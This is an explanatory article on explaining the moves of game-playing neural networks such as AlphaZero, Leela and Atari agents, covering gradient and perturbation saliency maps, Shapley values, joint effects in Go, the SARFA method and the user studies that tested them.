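# Explaining a game-playing network's moves with saliency maps and multitask networks

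## The game-playing network and what it means to explain its move

A game-playing neural network takes a position, such as a chessboard, a Go board or the screen of an Atari video game, as input and outputs numbers that a program uses to pick a move. The best of these programs play chess and Go far better than any human. An engine (a program that plays a board game) outputs its top-ranked move and a rating of the position. Press and Golubev (2026) point out in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that this leaves out the ideas behind the choice. Human players would like to know those ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that its developers thought a human would choose about once in 10,000 times, and people have studied the move ever since.

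### From the position to the move

Many of today's game-playing networks follow a design that DeepMind published in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a single network with two outputs and a search that uses both. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) extends the design to chess under the name AlphaZero.

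A small chess position can illustrate the steps. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on b2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and moving the rook to e8 gives checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

AlphaZero receives this position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 × 8. One grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a rook and a 0 everywhere else, so here it has a single 1, on e1. Each side has one such grid for every type of piece, and two more grids record repetitions. The program supplies these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it, and another seven grids cover castling rights, move counts and colour. None of the grids encodes that a rook is worth more than a pawn. The input for Go is 17 grids of 19 × 19, with eight for the player's own stones, eight for the opponent's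 and one for the colour to play.

The grids go into the trunk, the layers that all the network's outputs share. AlphaGo Zero's trunk has one convolutional block followed by 19 or 39 residual blocks. Each convolution recomputes every point of the board from the 3 × 3 patch around it, so information travels further across the board with every layer. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open project that follows the AlphaZero method, but its newer networks use a transformer, the type of network behind language models. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a recent version that takes in each of the 64 squares as a separate unit with 112 numbers. Its layers can pass information directly between any two squares.

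The trunk is followed by heads, each made of a few final layers that turn the trunk's result into one particular output. The policy head produces the policy, a probability for each legal move. AlphaZero's policy head has 4,672 outputs, 73 for each square that a piece might leave. One of them represents the mating move, seven squares straight ahead from e1. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest, which leaves 20 moves in this position. The value head produces the value, a single number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win) that estimates how well the game will go for the player to move.

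A third quantity that matters for explanation is the Q-value, written Q(s,a), which is the expected result of playing move a in position s. It differs from the value, which rates the position as a whole. AlphaGo Zero computes Q-values in its search, but its network does not output them. Some other networks do. *Three-Head Neural Network Architecture for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, by Gao, Müller and Hayward, describes a network for the board game Hex whose third head outputs a Q-value for every move. The Deep Q-Network, which plays Atari games, outputs only Q-values.

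### Training and search

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned from games against itself, 4.9 million of them in its first three-day run. Training adjusted the whole network to reduce one quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, where z is the actual result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. The second term pulls the policy towards the results of the search, where p(a) is the policy's probability for move a and π(a) is the share of the search spent on that move. The last term keeps the weights θ small. A network like this is end-to-end, meaning that training shapes all of it, from input to move, and people fix none of the intermediate steps. Nobody assigned a layer to king safety or open files, so the network has no labelled part where one could look up the reason for a move.

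Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network for the policy and another for the value (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Merging the two made the program slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves but raised its playing strength by about 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning roughly three games in four. Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain to faster computation and more of it to the trunk, which had to form a representation that served both tasks.

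A program could simply play the move with the highest policy probability. AlphaGo Zero searches first: it tries out sequences of future moves before choosing one. For every move in its growing tree of positions it stores the policy's probability P, the number of visits N so far, and a Q-value, which is the average of all the values found below that move. Each round, or simulation, starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest score

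Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

In the example, suppose the policy gives 0.60 to the quiet pawn move h3 and only 0.10 to the mating rook move, c is 1, and the first nine simulations have all gone through h3 with an average value of 0.10. The score of h3 is then 0.10 + 0.60 × 3/10 = 0.28. The untried rook move scores 0 + 0.10 × 3/1 = 0.30, so the tenth simulation tries it and reaches checkmate, which the rules count as a win. The rook move's Q-value becomes 1, and almost all later simulations choose it. When the search ends (AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training), the program plays the most visited move, here the rook to e8, even though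 the policy gave h3 a higher probability.

Search makes the network much stronger. In Silver and colleagues' tournament, the network was rated 3,055 Elo alone and 5,185 with search. Search also produces a principal variation, the sequence of best moves that a player or engine expects from both sides. But it complicates explanation, because a reason that fits the policy may not fit the move that the search selects.

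### Three meanings of "why this move?"

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they try to explain a player's whole policy, a stretch of play, or a single action. The question "Why this move?" concerns a single action, but it is still ambiguous.

The person asking may want to know which parts of the position mattered. In the example, these are the rook, the empty e-file and Black's three pawns. If Black's h-pawn stood on h6, the king could escape to h7 and the rook move would only be a check. White's pawn on h2 could move without changing anything important. One can test such an answer by altering the board and running the network again. A deliberate change to the input is called a perturbation.

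The question may also be about what the player expects to happen. The most direct answer is the principal variation, the expected line of play, but a bare list of moves often needs an explanation itself. Press and Golubev therefore compare two moves and ask what becomes true after only one of them, for example that a pawn has a clear path to the far side of the board. In the mating example the expected line is one move long, but in most positions the point of a move appears only several turns later and is not visible on the current board.

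Finally, the question may be about the computation that produced the move. Two networks could both pick the rook move, one because the arrangement of rook and pawns resembles thousands of training positions, the other because some of its layers compute that the king has no free square. The position and the move are the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the networks to tell them apart. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to detect a given concept in a network's internal activity. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a study of this type, found that a Leela network internally represents later moves of a winning line and that its output depends on these representations.

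### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what produced the output.

The network in the chess engine Leela, playing without search, sometimes chooses a quiet move when a forced checkmate is available. A commentator would say that it missed the mate, and chess players would accept this, since that is the normal reason when a human does the same thing. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activity of each intermediate layer through the policy head to see which move the network would have chosen had it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked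 the right move first but the final output replaced it, usually with a quieter move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. When the researchers pushed the internal activity away from safe play, the network returned to the right move in 71.7% of cases. "It missed the mate" is therefore a plausible explanation but an unfaithful one for these positions, because the network had ranked the mating move first partway through and a learned preference for safety then displaced it.

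So approval from human readers, even strong players, cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also expect that no method will be perfectly faithful, and they argue for measuring how faithful a method is.

Many useful explanations of a move make no claim about the network. "The rook move wins because the pawns trap the king" is true of the chess position, whatever happened inside the program. Press and Golubev say that their explanations are of this kind. They test whether a stated idea separates good continuations from bad ones, and leave aside whether the engine reasons that way. Such an explanation may be all a student of the game wants, but it gives no evidence about what caused the move.

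### Why games suit this research

Outside games, it is often hard to tell whether an explanation is right, because nobody knows all the facts that affected the decision. In chess, by contrast, the whole state is visible, a program can list every legal move, and an engine can independently evaluate a move's quality (Parfenova, 2026, *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*). That engine is usually Stockfish, the top-rated chess engine, which examines millions of positions per second.

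Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, adds that a game is a closed system, so no outside influences confuse the result, and that researchers can see how it continues. If an explanation marks a piece as decisive, a researcher can continue the game to see whether that piece decides it, or remove the piece and let the program play out the altered position. Pálsson also removed particular knowledge from programs and used their loss of strength in tournaments to estimate how much that knowledge had mattered. Chess has centuries of teaching literature, and older engines contain hand-written formulas for many of its ideas, such as mobility or king safety, so researchers already have a vocabulary to test against.

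Atari games share only part of this. A researcher can rerun them from a chosen moment, but the input consists of pixels, so it is less obvious what would correspond to removing a piece. Even in chess, an engine evaluates only the move, not the reason offered for it, and a good move can come with a false explanation.

### Two ways to supply a reason

A saliency map scores each part of the input, such as a square, stone or pixel, by how much an output depends on it. For board games, the basic method is to remove a piece, run the network again and record how much the policy, value or Q-value changes. The scores form a heat map when drawn over the board. In the example, the rook on e1 and the pawns around Black's king should stand out. The method works on a trained network without changing its weights. It addresses which parts of the position mattered, and Jacovi and Goldberg treat such a map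 as a testable claim that erasing the highest-scoring parts should change the decision.

The other approach trains the network to output a reason along with its move. A multitask network learns several tasks at once, using one trunk and several heads. AlphaGo Zero's network is one example, with the policy and the value as its two tasks. Researchers can add an explanation head, trained to output a reason for the move as a label ("back-rank mate"), a set of numbers or a text. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents a related design called QUEEN, in which a small language model reads the internal activity of a Leela network and writes a best move, a principal variation and a passage of prose. Outputs like these can address what the player expects to happen, which a heat map cannot. But training a model to produce them requires examples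 of reasons, which come from people or other programs. Jacovi and Goldberg use a text generator trained on human explanations as their standard example of an output that is built to be plausible, with no guarantee of being faithful.

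## How saliency maps are computed for a game position

A saliency map is computed for one output of the network, so one position can have several maps. The output can be the policy, the value or the Q-value of a particular move. In the mating example, Black's rook on b2 doesn't affect whether White's rook move to e8 is mate, so a map for the Q-value of that move should leave Black's rook unmarked. A map for the quiet pawn move h3 should mark it, because the game continues after h3 and Black's rook takes part.

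Most of the methods below date from before 2020, and researchers first built several of them for image classifiers. Saulières surveys papers up to 2024 and counts 32 works on saliency maps for players trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards such as points or wins). Seven of them use gradients, ten use perturbations and 15 use an attention mechanism inside the network. Another 13 works use approximations of the Shapley value, a measure from game theory.

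### Gradients

A gradient map measures how much an output would change if one input number changed very slightly. The network first processes the position as usual. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, then runs from the chosen output back to the input and yields one derivative for every input number. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, derive the map from a linear approximation of the Q-value around the current Atari screen s₀:

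Q(s,a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s,a)/∂s at s₀

Each entry of w corresponds to one pixel. If the entry is far from zero, a slight change in that pixel's brightness would noticeably change the Q-value of move a.

Derivatives suit pixels better than chess pieces, because a pixel can change slightly, while a piece is either on a square or not. The derivative for White's rook on e1 describes the effect of changing the 1 in AlphaZero's rook grid to 0.99, a value the network never saw there in training. Someone asking how much the rook matters wants to know the effect of changing the 1 to 0, which can be very different. For example, value heads often end in tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the value depends on the rook's entry x as tanh(3x). With the rook on the board, the value is 0.995 and the derivative is about 0.03, so the map suggests that the rook hardly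 matters, even though removing it lowers the value to 0.

Empty squares also have derivatives, one for each type of piece that could stand there. The derivative for d4 in the queen grid measures how the value would change if the input for a queen on d4 increased slightly. Showing a single colour per square requires combining these derivatives or discarding most of them.

Raw gradients also produce hard-to-interpret maps on Atari screens, as Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They suspect this is because a gradient can point towards any change in the pixels, including changes that make no sense as a game screen. Several variants try to produce cleaner maps. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, list SmoothGrad, which samples the gradient at many points around the input,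 and methods such as DeepLIFT, which pass scores backwards through the network using rules other than the ordinary derivative. Most gradient methods are fast because a map takes about one forward and one backward pass.

### Perturbations

Perturbation methods need nothing from inside the network, but every change to the input costs another run.

Greydanus and colleagues' version blurs one small patch of an Atari frame at a time. For a point (i,j), it mixes the frame I with a blurred copy A:

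I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

The mask M is highest at (i,j) and fades towards 0 within a few pixels, so the blur affects only that neighbourhood. If the ball in Pong is there, the network no longer receives its exact position. Earlier researchers covered patches of an image with a grey square, but the square adds its own edges and colour. Greydanus and colleagues note that it might increase an image classifier's confidence that the image contains an elephant.

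Each patch then receives two scores, one for the policy and one for the value:

S_policy = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²  
S_value = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here u is the list of raw scores the policy head gives the moves before converting those scores to probabilities. If three moves have raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the blur changes them to 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0, the patch's score is ½ (1² + 0² + 0.5²) = 0.625. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in both directions, which makes 256 patches for an 80 × 80 frame, and enlarged the result to the size of the screen.

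Squaring removes the sign, so the value map does not show whether an object helps or threatens the player. The policy score adds up the changes for all moves, so a patch can score highly because it affects a move the player was never going to choose. A later method, SARFA, corrects for this.

Iyer and colleagues keep the sign and look only at the chosen move. Their program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with small template images. It paints over one object with the background colour, which gives a new screen s′, and computes

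w = Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)

The value of w is positive if the object raises the expected result of move a and negative if the object lowers it. If the Q-value of moving right is 12 with a ghost on the screen and 15 without it, w is −3 for the ghost. The number of runs grows with the number of objects instead of the number of patches.

Removing objects carries over to chess more easily than blurring does, since each piece is already a separate object. In the mating example, removing any of Black's three pawns would lower an accurate Q-value for the rook move. But some removals have no clear meaning. Without the rook on e1, the move to e8 has no Q-value because it doesn't exist, and a position without a king is illegal. Removing a pawn opens a file, so the pawn's score combines the effect of losing it with the effect of the new gap. The researcher also has to decide whether to delete the piece from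 the seven earlier positions in AlphaZero's input.

### What the maps showed in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues applied their maps to three players that performed above human level, after guessing each player's strategy from ordinary video. Their Pong player won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. The researchers concluded from the maps that the player had learned a fixed series of movements that works because this opponent is fully predictable. While the ball approached, the maps marked the player's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball, and after the shot they marked only the ball. On video, the player had instead seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top.

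In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from the video whether the player aimed at single aliens or fired at dense groups. The policy map highlighted one particular alien before the shot, and the value map highlighted it shortly before the hit, which is consistent with deliberate aiming. In Breakout, strong players dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tunnel's location appeared abruptly in the value map and stayed there until the tunnel was finished, although the researchers had expected it to stand out from early in the game.

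Maps also helped to diagnose weak players. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of some partly trained players marked the corridors but not the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the player received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

These interpretations go beyond what the scores show. The blur affects only the current frame, but the networks also had a memory layer that carried information over from earlier frames. In Pong, the network could have used its memory of the ball to move the paddle even if the ball's score was close to zero. When Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of the memory by 1%, the policies for Pong and Breakout changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, but the researchers point out that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) later tested such interpretations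 by altering the games, and they recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, not as explanations.

A firmer test needs a player whose reasons are known in advance. To create such players, Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels at the top of every frame that encoded the move a strong player would make. They trained one set of networks to predict the strong player's moves with these hints. A control set received random hints, so it had to use the game itself. Both sets reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly differed in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out for the networks that relied on them. So the method can expose a player that makes good moves for the wrong reason, at least when the hint is confined to one spot and the network depends on it heavily.

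They then showed 31 students videos of both kinds of Breakout player and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 35.5% correctly chose the control player and 48.4% chose the one that used the hints. With maps, 58.1% chose the control player and 25.8% chose the other. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so a second viewing may account for part of the improvement.

Iyer and colleagues gave 40 participants a harder task, which was to predict the next move in Ms. Pac-Man. Half saw screenshots and half saw object maps. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference. Results varied widely between scenes. In one scene, 75% of the screenshot group expected the player to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards the pellets. Unlike the screenshot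 group, the map group could not see what the shaded objects were or where the walls stood.

### Attention built into the player

The methods so far examine an already trained network. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) instead builds region scoring into the player. Its player, Region Sensitive Rainbow, is based on Rainbow, an improved version of the Deep Q-Network.

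The network's first layers turn four consecutive frames into a 7 × 7 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. A small added module gives every cell a score and normalises the scores into weights. The network multiplies each cell's 64 numbers by its weight, and the later layers compute the Q-values from the result. In the racing game Enduro, the module produced two sets of weights, and the network added the two weighted grids. The module learned its weights from the game's rewards along with the rest of the network, without anyone labelling the important regions.

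These weights are part of the computation that produces the move, which gives them an advantage over a score calculated afterwards. But laying the 7 × 7 grid over the picture puts the marks in the wrong places, because each cell draws on an area of the screen larger than its own square. Yang and colleagues therefore took the highest-scoring cell and computed the gradient of its score with respect to the pixels. The resulting picture is a gradient map of the attention score, so it has some of the weaknesses of gradients.

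In Enduro, one of the two maps usually followed the player's own car and the other marked cars further ahead. Once the player had overtaken enough cars for the day, both maps moved to the flags that signal completion, and the player stopped driving, since further overtaking earned nothing. Shortly before the next day began, one map shifted to the mountains and the sky, whose colours change at dawn, and the player started driving again. Another time, with 13 cars still to pass, one map moved from the road to the mileage counter, but the driving did not noticeably change. A large weight shows that a region's features reached the later layers at greater strength, but those layers may not have used them to choose the move.

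Yang and colleagues report that the module also improved the player's results. But the module has to be part of the network during training, so it cannot be used to explain a network trained without it.

### Shapley values

Scoring pieces one at a time fails when one piece can replace another. If the mating example had a second white rook on d1, either rook could give mate on the eighth rank. Removing one rook would still leave the other able to mate, so both would score zero in a map of the value, even though removing both would leave White with no mate.

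The Shapley value deals with this by measuring a piece's contribution in many different company. It comes from the study of how to divide a joint profit fairly among partners. Let N be the set of n pieces under study and v(S) the network's output when only the pieces in S are on the board, along with everything that stays fixed. The Shapley value of piece i is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

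with the sum running over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change that piece i makes when it joins S. The first is a weight that makes the whole sum equal to the average change over every order in which the pieces could arrive on the board.

In this example, the three pieces are the two rooks and Black's pawn on h7, and v is 1 if White can mate at once and 0 otherwise. Mate requires the pawn and at least one rook. The pieces can be added in six orders. In four of them, the pawn is added after at least one rook and completes the mate. In the other two, the pawn is added first and the next rook completes the mate.

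| Piece | Drop in v when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| White rook on d1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| White rook on e1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Black pawn on h7 | 1 | 2/3 |

The rooks now receive credit, and the three values add up to 1, the full difference between having all three pieces and having none.

Computing the average exactly requires evaluating a position for every subset of the pieces. Ten pieces have 1,024 subsets, and the 32 pieces at the start of a chess game have more than four billion. In practice, researchers estimate the average from a sample of subsets or use an approximation such as SHAP.

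Most of these subsets also produce boards that never occur in play, and the network's output for them may mean little. Wäldchen and colleagues addressed this in Connect Four by training a network from the start on positions in which the colours of up to half the pieces were hidden at random. Their input has one grid for each player's pieces and one for the free fields. Deleting a piece's entry from its owner's grid hides its colour, but the free-field grid still shows that the field is occupied and which moves are legal. The resulting player won 79.3% of its games against a search program running 500 simulations per move, compared with 97.2% for a player trained on complete positions. The method works only for players trained in this way, and it does not transfer directly to chess, where the legal moves depend on the type and colour of each piece.

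### Joint effects of stones in Go

Shapley values still give each piece a single number, so they do not show that the pawn and a rook work together while the two rooks duplicate each other. This is a serious limitation in Go, because all stones are alike and their strength comes from the shapes they form.

Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AlphaGo*, studied how a newly played stone combines with those already on the board. They used the value network of ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero's method. They trained smaller networks to imitate it, each seeing only a 10 × 10 or 13 × 13 region of the board, and picked out the regions where the new stone had the most effect. Then they compared the activity inside the networks with and without the new stone, and traced the changed units back to the other stones that fed into them. Strong amateur players provided a check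 on the maps' plausibility, but not their faithfulness. The players marked the stones that they thought worked with or against the new one. Their marks had an overlap of only 0.36 with the computed maps, on a scale from 0 to 1, although they rated the maps 3.7 out of 5 on average.

A more exact approach splits the output into joint effects. The joint effect of a set S is whatever it contributes beyond all its smaller subsets:

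I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

In the chess example, the pawn and the d1 rook have a joint effect of 1, and so do the pawn and the e1 rook. All three pieces together have a joint effect of −1, which corrects for counting the same mate twice. Every other effect is zero. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) proves that an input's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of the effects it takes part in. The pawn therefore receives ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔, as in the table.

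They also define a score for a group of pieces, which is the sum of the group's proportional shares of every effect that includes all its members. The pawn and the d1 rook score 1 − ⅔ = ⅓ as a group, although their individual Shapley values add up to ⅚. The difference of ½ is the pawn's share of its joint effect with the other rook, which is not in this group. Zheng and colleagues show that such gaps always come from effects that involve only some of a group's members, so no choice of single-piece scores can remove them.

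Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, applied this to the value network of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. To limit the computation, they chose ten stones per position, five of each colour, and treated the others as fixed background. They also added a second kind of effect, which is present when at least one stone in a set is on the board. When stones can replace each other, this effect describes them more simply than a sum of positive and negative terms does.

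Removing stones distorted the network's estimate when it left one colour with far more stones than the other. Real games have about equal numbers of black and white stones, and in these unbalanced positions the estimate levelled off instead of rising in proportion. This produced spurious effects involving many stones at once, which the researchers reduced by subtracting a typical score for each degree of imbalance. After this correction, more than 90% of the effects were small, and about 100 to 250 were enough to describe a position. Any list of 1,024 outputs can be rewritten as 1,024 joint effects, so it is mostly a matter of arithmetic that the effects add up to the network's outputs. The small number of effects needed is more informative, although the fitting procedure itself looks for the split with the smallest total effect.

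Professional players then examined the scores of selected groups. Some scores made sense to them. For example, adding one white stone to a white shape lowered the group's score, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. They were puzzled by other scores, such as those in a position where a group of four stones scored 1.34 in White's favour, but replacing one with a different stone changed the score to 1.71 in Black's favour. Zhou and colleagues regard such cases as possible new knowledge about Go, but the scores could equally result from the unnatural boards that the method has to evaluate.

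## Saliency maps for one chosen move

The perturbation maps described so far often mark pieces that matter to the position but have little to do with the chosen move. In *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) designed a map for a single move to correct this. They wanted to find out which pieces influenced AlphaZero's chess moves, but existing methods either missed important pieces or marked irrelevant ones.

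In the main example, White moves a bishop to b6 (Bb6). The move exploits the position of Black's queen and rook, and a white knight protects the bishop there. A good map for Bb6 should therefore mark Black's queen and rook and the white knight. Older perturbation methods also marked White's queen and Black's pawn on c6.

White's queen stands out because it is so valuable. Removing it lowers the Q-value of nearly every move, but Bb6 remains about as good relative to the alternatives. The pawn on c6 stands out because removing it makes a different bishop move, Bb4, much better, so Bb6 loses its lead although nothing about Bb6 itself has changed.

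Puri and colleagues therefore require a salient piece to be both specific and relevant to the move. A piece is specific if removing it hurts that move more than the alternatives, and relevant if removing it leaves the alternatives mostly unchanged. White's queen is not specific to Bb6, and the pawn on c6 is not relevant to that move.

### The formula

SARFA needs the Q-values of all legal moves in the original position s and in the position s′, which lacks one piece. It first applies a softmax, which turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

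P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), with the sum running over all legal moves b

Only the differences between Q-values affect these shares. If the loss of the queen lowered every Q-value by the same amount, all the shares would stay the same. Specificity is the drop in the share of the chosen move â:

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen move and applies the softmax to the other moves alone. Call the resulting shares R. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares differs from another, compares them before and after the removal:

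D = Σ R(s′,a) · ln [ R(s′,a) / R(s,a) ], with the sum running over all moves except â

K = 1 / (1 + D)

If the alternatives keep their shares, D is 0 and K is 1. The more the removal reshuffles them, the smaller K becomes. The piece's final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a piece needs both properties to score highly. The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. The harmonic mean also only makes sense for positive numbers, so SARFA, unlike Iyer and colleagues' signed score, is limited to pieces that support the move.

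SARFA does not need access to the player's internal workings. Puri and colleagues ran most of their chess experiments on Stockfish 10, which combines search with hand-written rules for rating positions and has no neural network. They also made maps for MiniGo, a Go network trained by AlphaGo's method, and for the Atari networks that Greydanus and colleagues had studied.

AlphaZero's network does not output Q-values, so a researcher would have to get them another way. One option is to run the value head on the position after every legal move. With 30 legal moves and 20 removable pieces, one map takes 630 evaluations. Another option is to use the averages from the search, but the search rarely visits moves that look bad, and K depends on the Q-values of those moves too.

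### A worked example

Suppose White has only three legal moves, a, b and c, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and plays a. The softmax assigns move a a share of 0.665. The table shows the effect of removing White's queen, a white knight or a black pawn. The last two columns give the scores under older methods. The first is the drop in Q(a), as in Iyer and colleagues' method. The second is half the sum of squared changes over all moves, as in Greydanus and colleagues' policy score, but with Q-values in place of the policy head's raw scores.

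| Piece removed | New Q-values of a, b, c | Δp | K | SARFA score | Drop in Q(a) | Squared change, all moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.453 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 2 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 4.5 |

Removing the queen lowers every move's Q-value by 1, so the shares do not change and the queen scores 0. Removing the knight lowers only move a's Q-value, and a's share falls from 0.665 to 0.212. Because b and c keep their Q-values, K is 1, and the knight scores 2 × 0.453 / 1.453 = 0.62.

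Removing the pawn leaves Q(a) at 2 but raises Q(c) from 0 to 3, so a's share falls to 0.245. Between b and c alone, c's share rises from 0.27 to 0.88. These changes give D = 0.83, K = 0.55 and a score of 0.48.

So SARFA only reduces the pawn's score from 0.59, which it would have been if K were 1, to 0.48. That is still about three quarters of the knight's score, and the pawn would be clearly visible on a heat map. The simple drop in Q(a), which wrongly marks the queen, gives the pawn 0.

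Whether the pawn should have a saliency of 0 depends on the question. The pawn is a good answer to why White played move a instead of move c, because c would have been the best move without it. But it is irrelevant to why move a is good.

The relevance term also has a limited effect. If removing the pawn raised Q(c) to 10 instead of 3, the pawn's score would rise slightly to 0.52, because Δp would grow while K could not fall below 0.43. If the removal raised Q(b) from 1 to 3 and left Q(c) unchanged, the score would be 0.55. Move b already had the larger share among the alternatives, so raising it changes their shares less than raising c does.

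The scores also depend on the units of the Q-values. Doubling every Q-value in the example raises the knight's score from 0.62 to 0.86 and lowers the pawn's from 0.48 to 0.46, although the player's preferences are the same. AlphaZero's scale runs only from −1 to +1. With 30 legal moves, a certain win among 29 certain losses would have a share of 0.20, and Δp could never exceed that. Stockfish rates positions in pawns, and differences of 3 or more are common. Two players' maps are therefore hard to compare unless someone first converts their Q-values to a common scale.

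### Maps of chess tactics

Puri and colleagues illustrate the method with positions in which Stockfish finds a tactic. In one, White gives up the queen by capturing on h7. Black's king has to take the queen, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h5, because White's bishop guards the escape square g6. The SARFA map marks the queen, the rook and the bishop.

In another position, a white rook captures on d6 and a black rook recaptures. White's bishop now pins that rook, which means it cannot move away without exposing its king, so White can attack it again with the e4 pawn. The map marks this pawn even though it plays no part in the first move. Stockfish's Q-values come from a search, so a piece can receive a score for something it does several moves later.

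The maps also differ between moves in the same position, as they should. When Puri and colleagues mapped the three best moves in one position, the pawn on g7 stood out only in the map for the queen move that protects it.

A map of this kind still does not show when each piece becomes important. In *PVCFA*, the developer mrcMlnr addresses this by removing pieces at each step along an expected line of play. The resulting maps, made for the same puzzles Puri and colleagues used, show how pieces take part in the whole line, not only its first move.

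### The puzzle study

To test whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, each with one correct move. Each puzzle came with no map or with one from one of three methods. Pálsson gives the players' ratings as 1600 to 2000 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.67% |
| SARFA | 72.41% |
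| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% |

Players with SARFA maps also solved the puzzles faster than players with either of the two older kinds of map, who did worse than players with no map. Puri and colleagues think Greydanus and colleagues' maps confused players by marking many pieces unrelated to the tactic.

They write that the Iyer maps mark few pieces and were marginally better than no map, but in their table, players with these maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map. At least one of these claims must be wrong, so the study is weak evidence about that method.

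This discrepancy does not affect the gain of about 16 percentage points from SARFA maps. Forty players and 15 puzzles give at most 600 answers, or about 150 for each condition if Puri and colleagues divided them evenly. With that many answers, the gain would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the answers all come from the same 15 puzzles, so the result might not hold for other puzzles.

It is also unclear what the gain measures. A SARFA map explains one particular move, and in a puzzle the natural move to explain is the solution. In the queen sacrifice example, the map marked the piece that has to move. Such a map reveals part of the answer, so players could use it as a hint without learning anything about how Stockfish chose the move. They might have done just as well if a chess coach had marked the same pieces.

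*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) separates some of these effects experimentally. The researchers recommended moves in chess puzzles and gave learners no explanation, a placebic explanation (one that looks like a reason but contains no useful information) or an explanation that taught the tactic. They then tested the learners on further positions. The placebic condition shows how much of any benefit comes from merely receiving an explanation, and the later test measures learning rather than the use of a hint. Because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, the experiment does not show whether a computed map would have the same effect.

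### Positions marked by experts

Puri and colleagues also compared their maps with human judgement. For the *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), three chess experts marked the pieces they considered important in 100 puzzles. The researchers measured how well each method's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. SARFA reached 0.92, the highest of the methods they compared.

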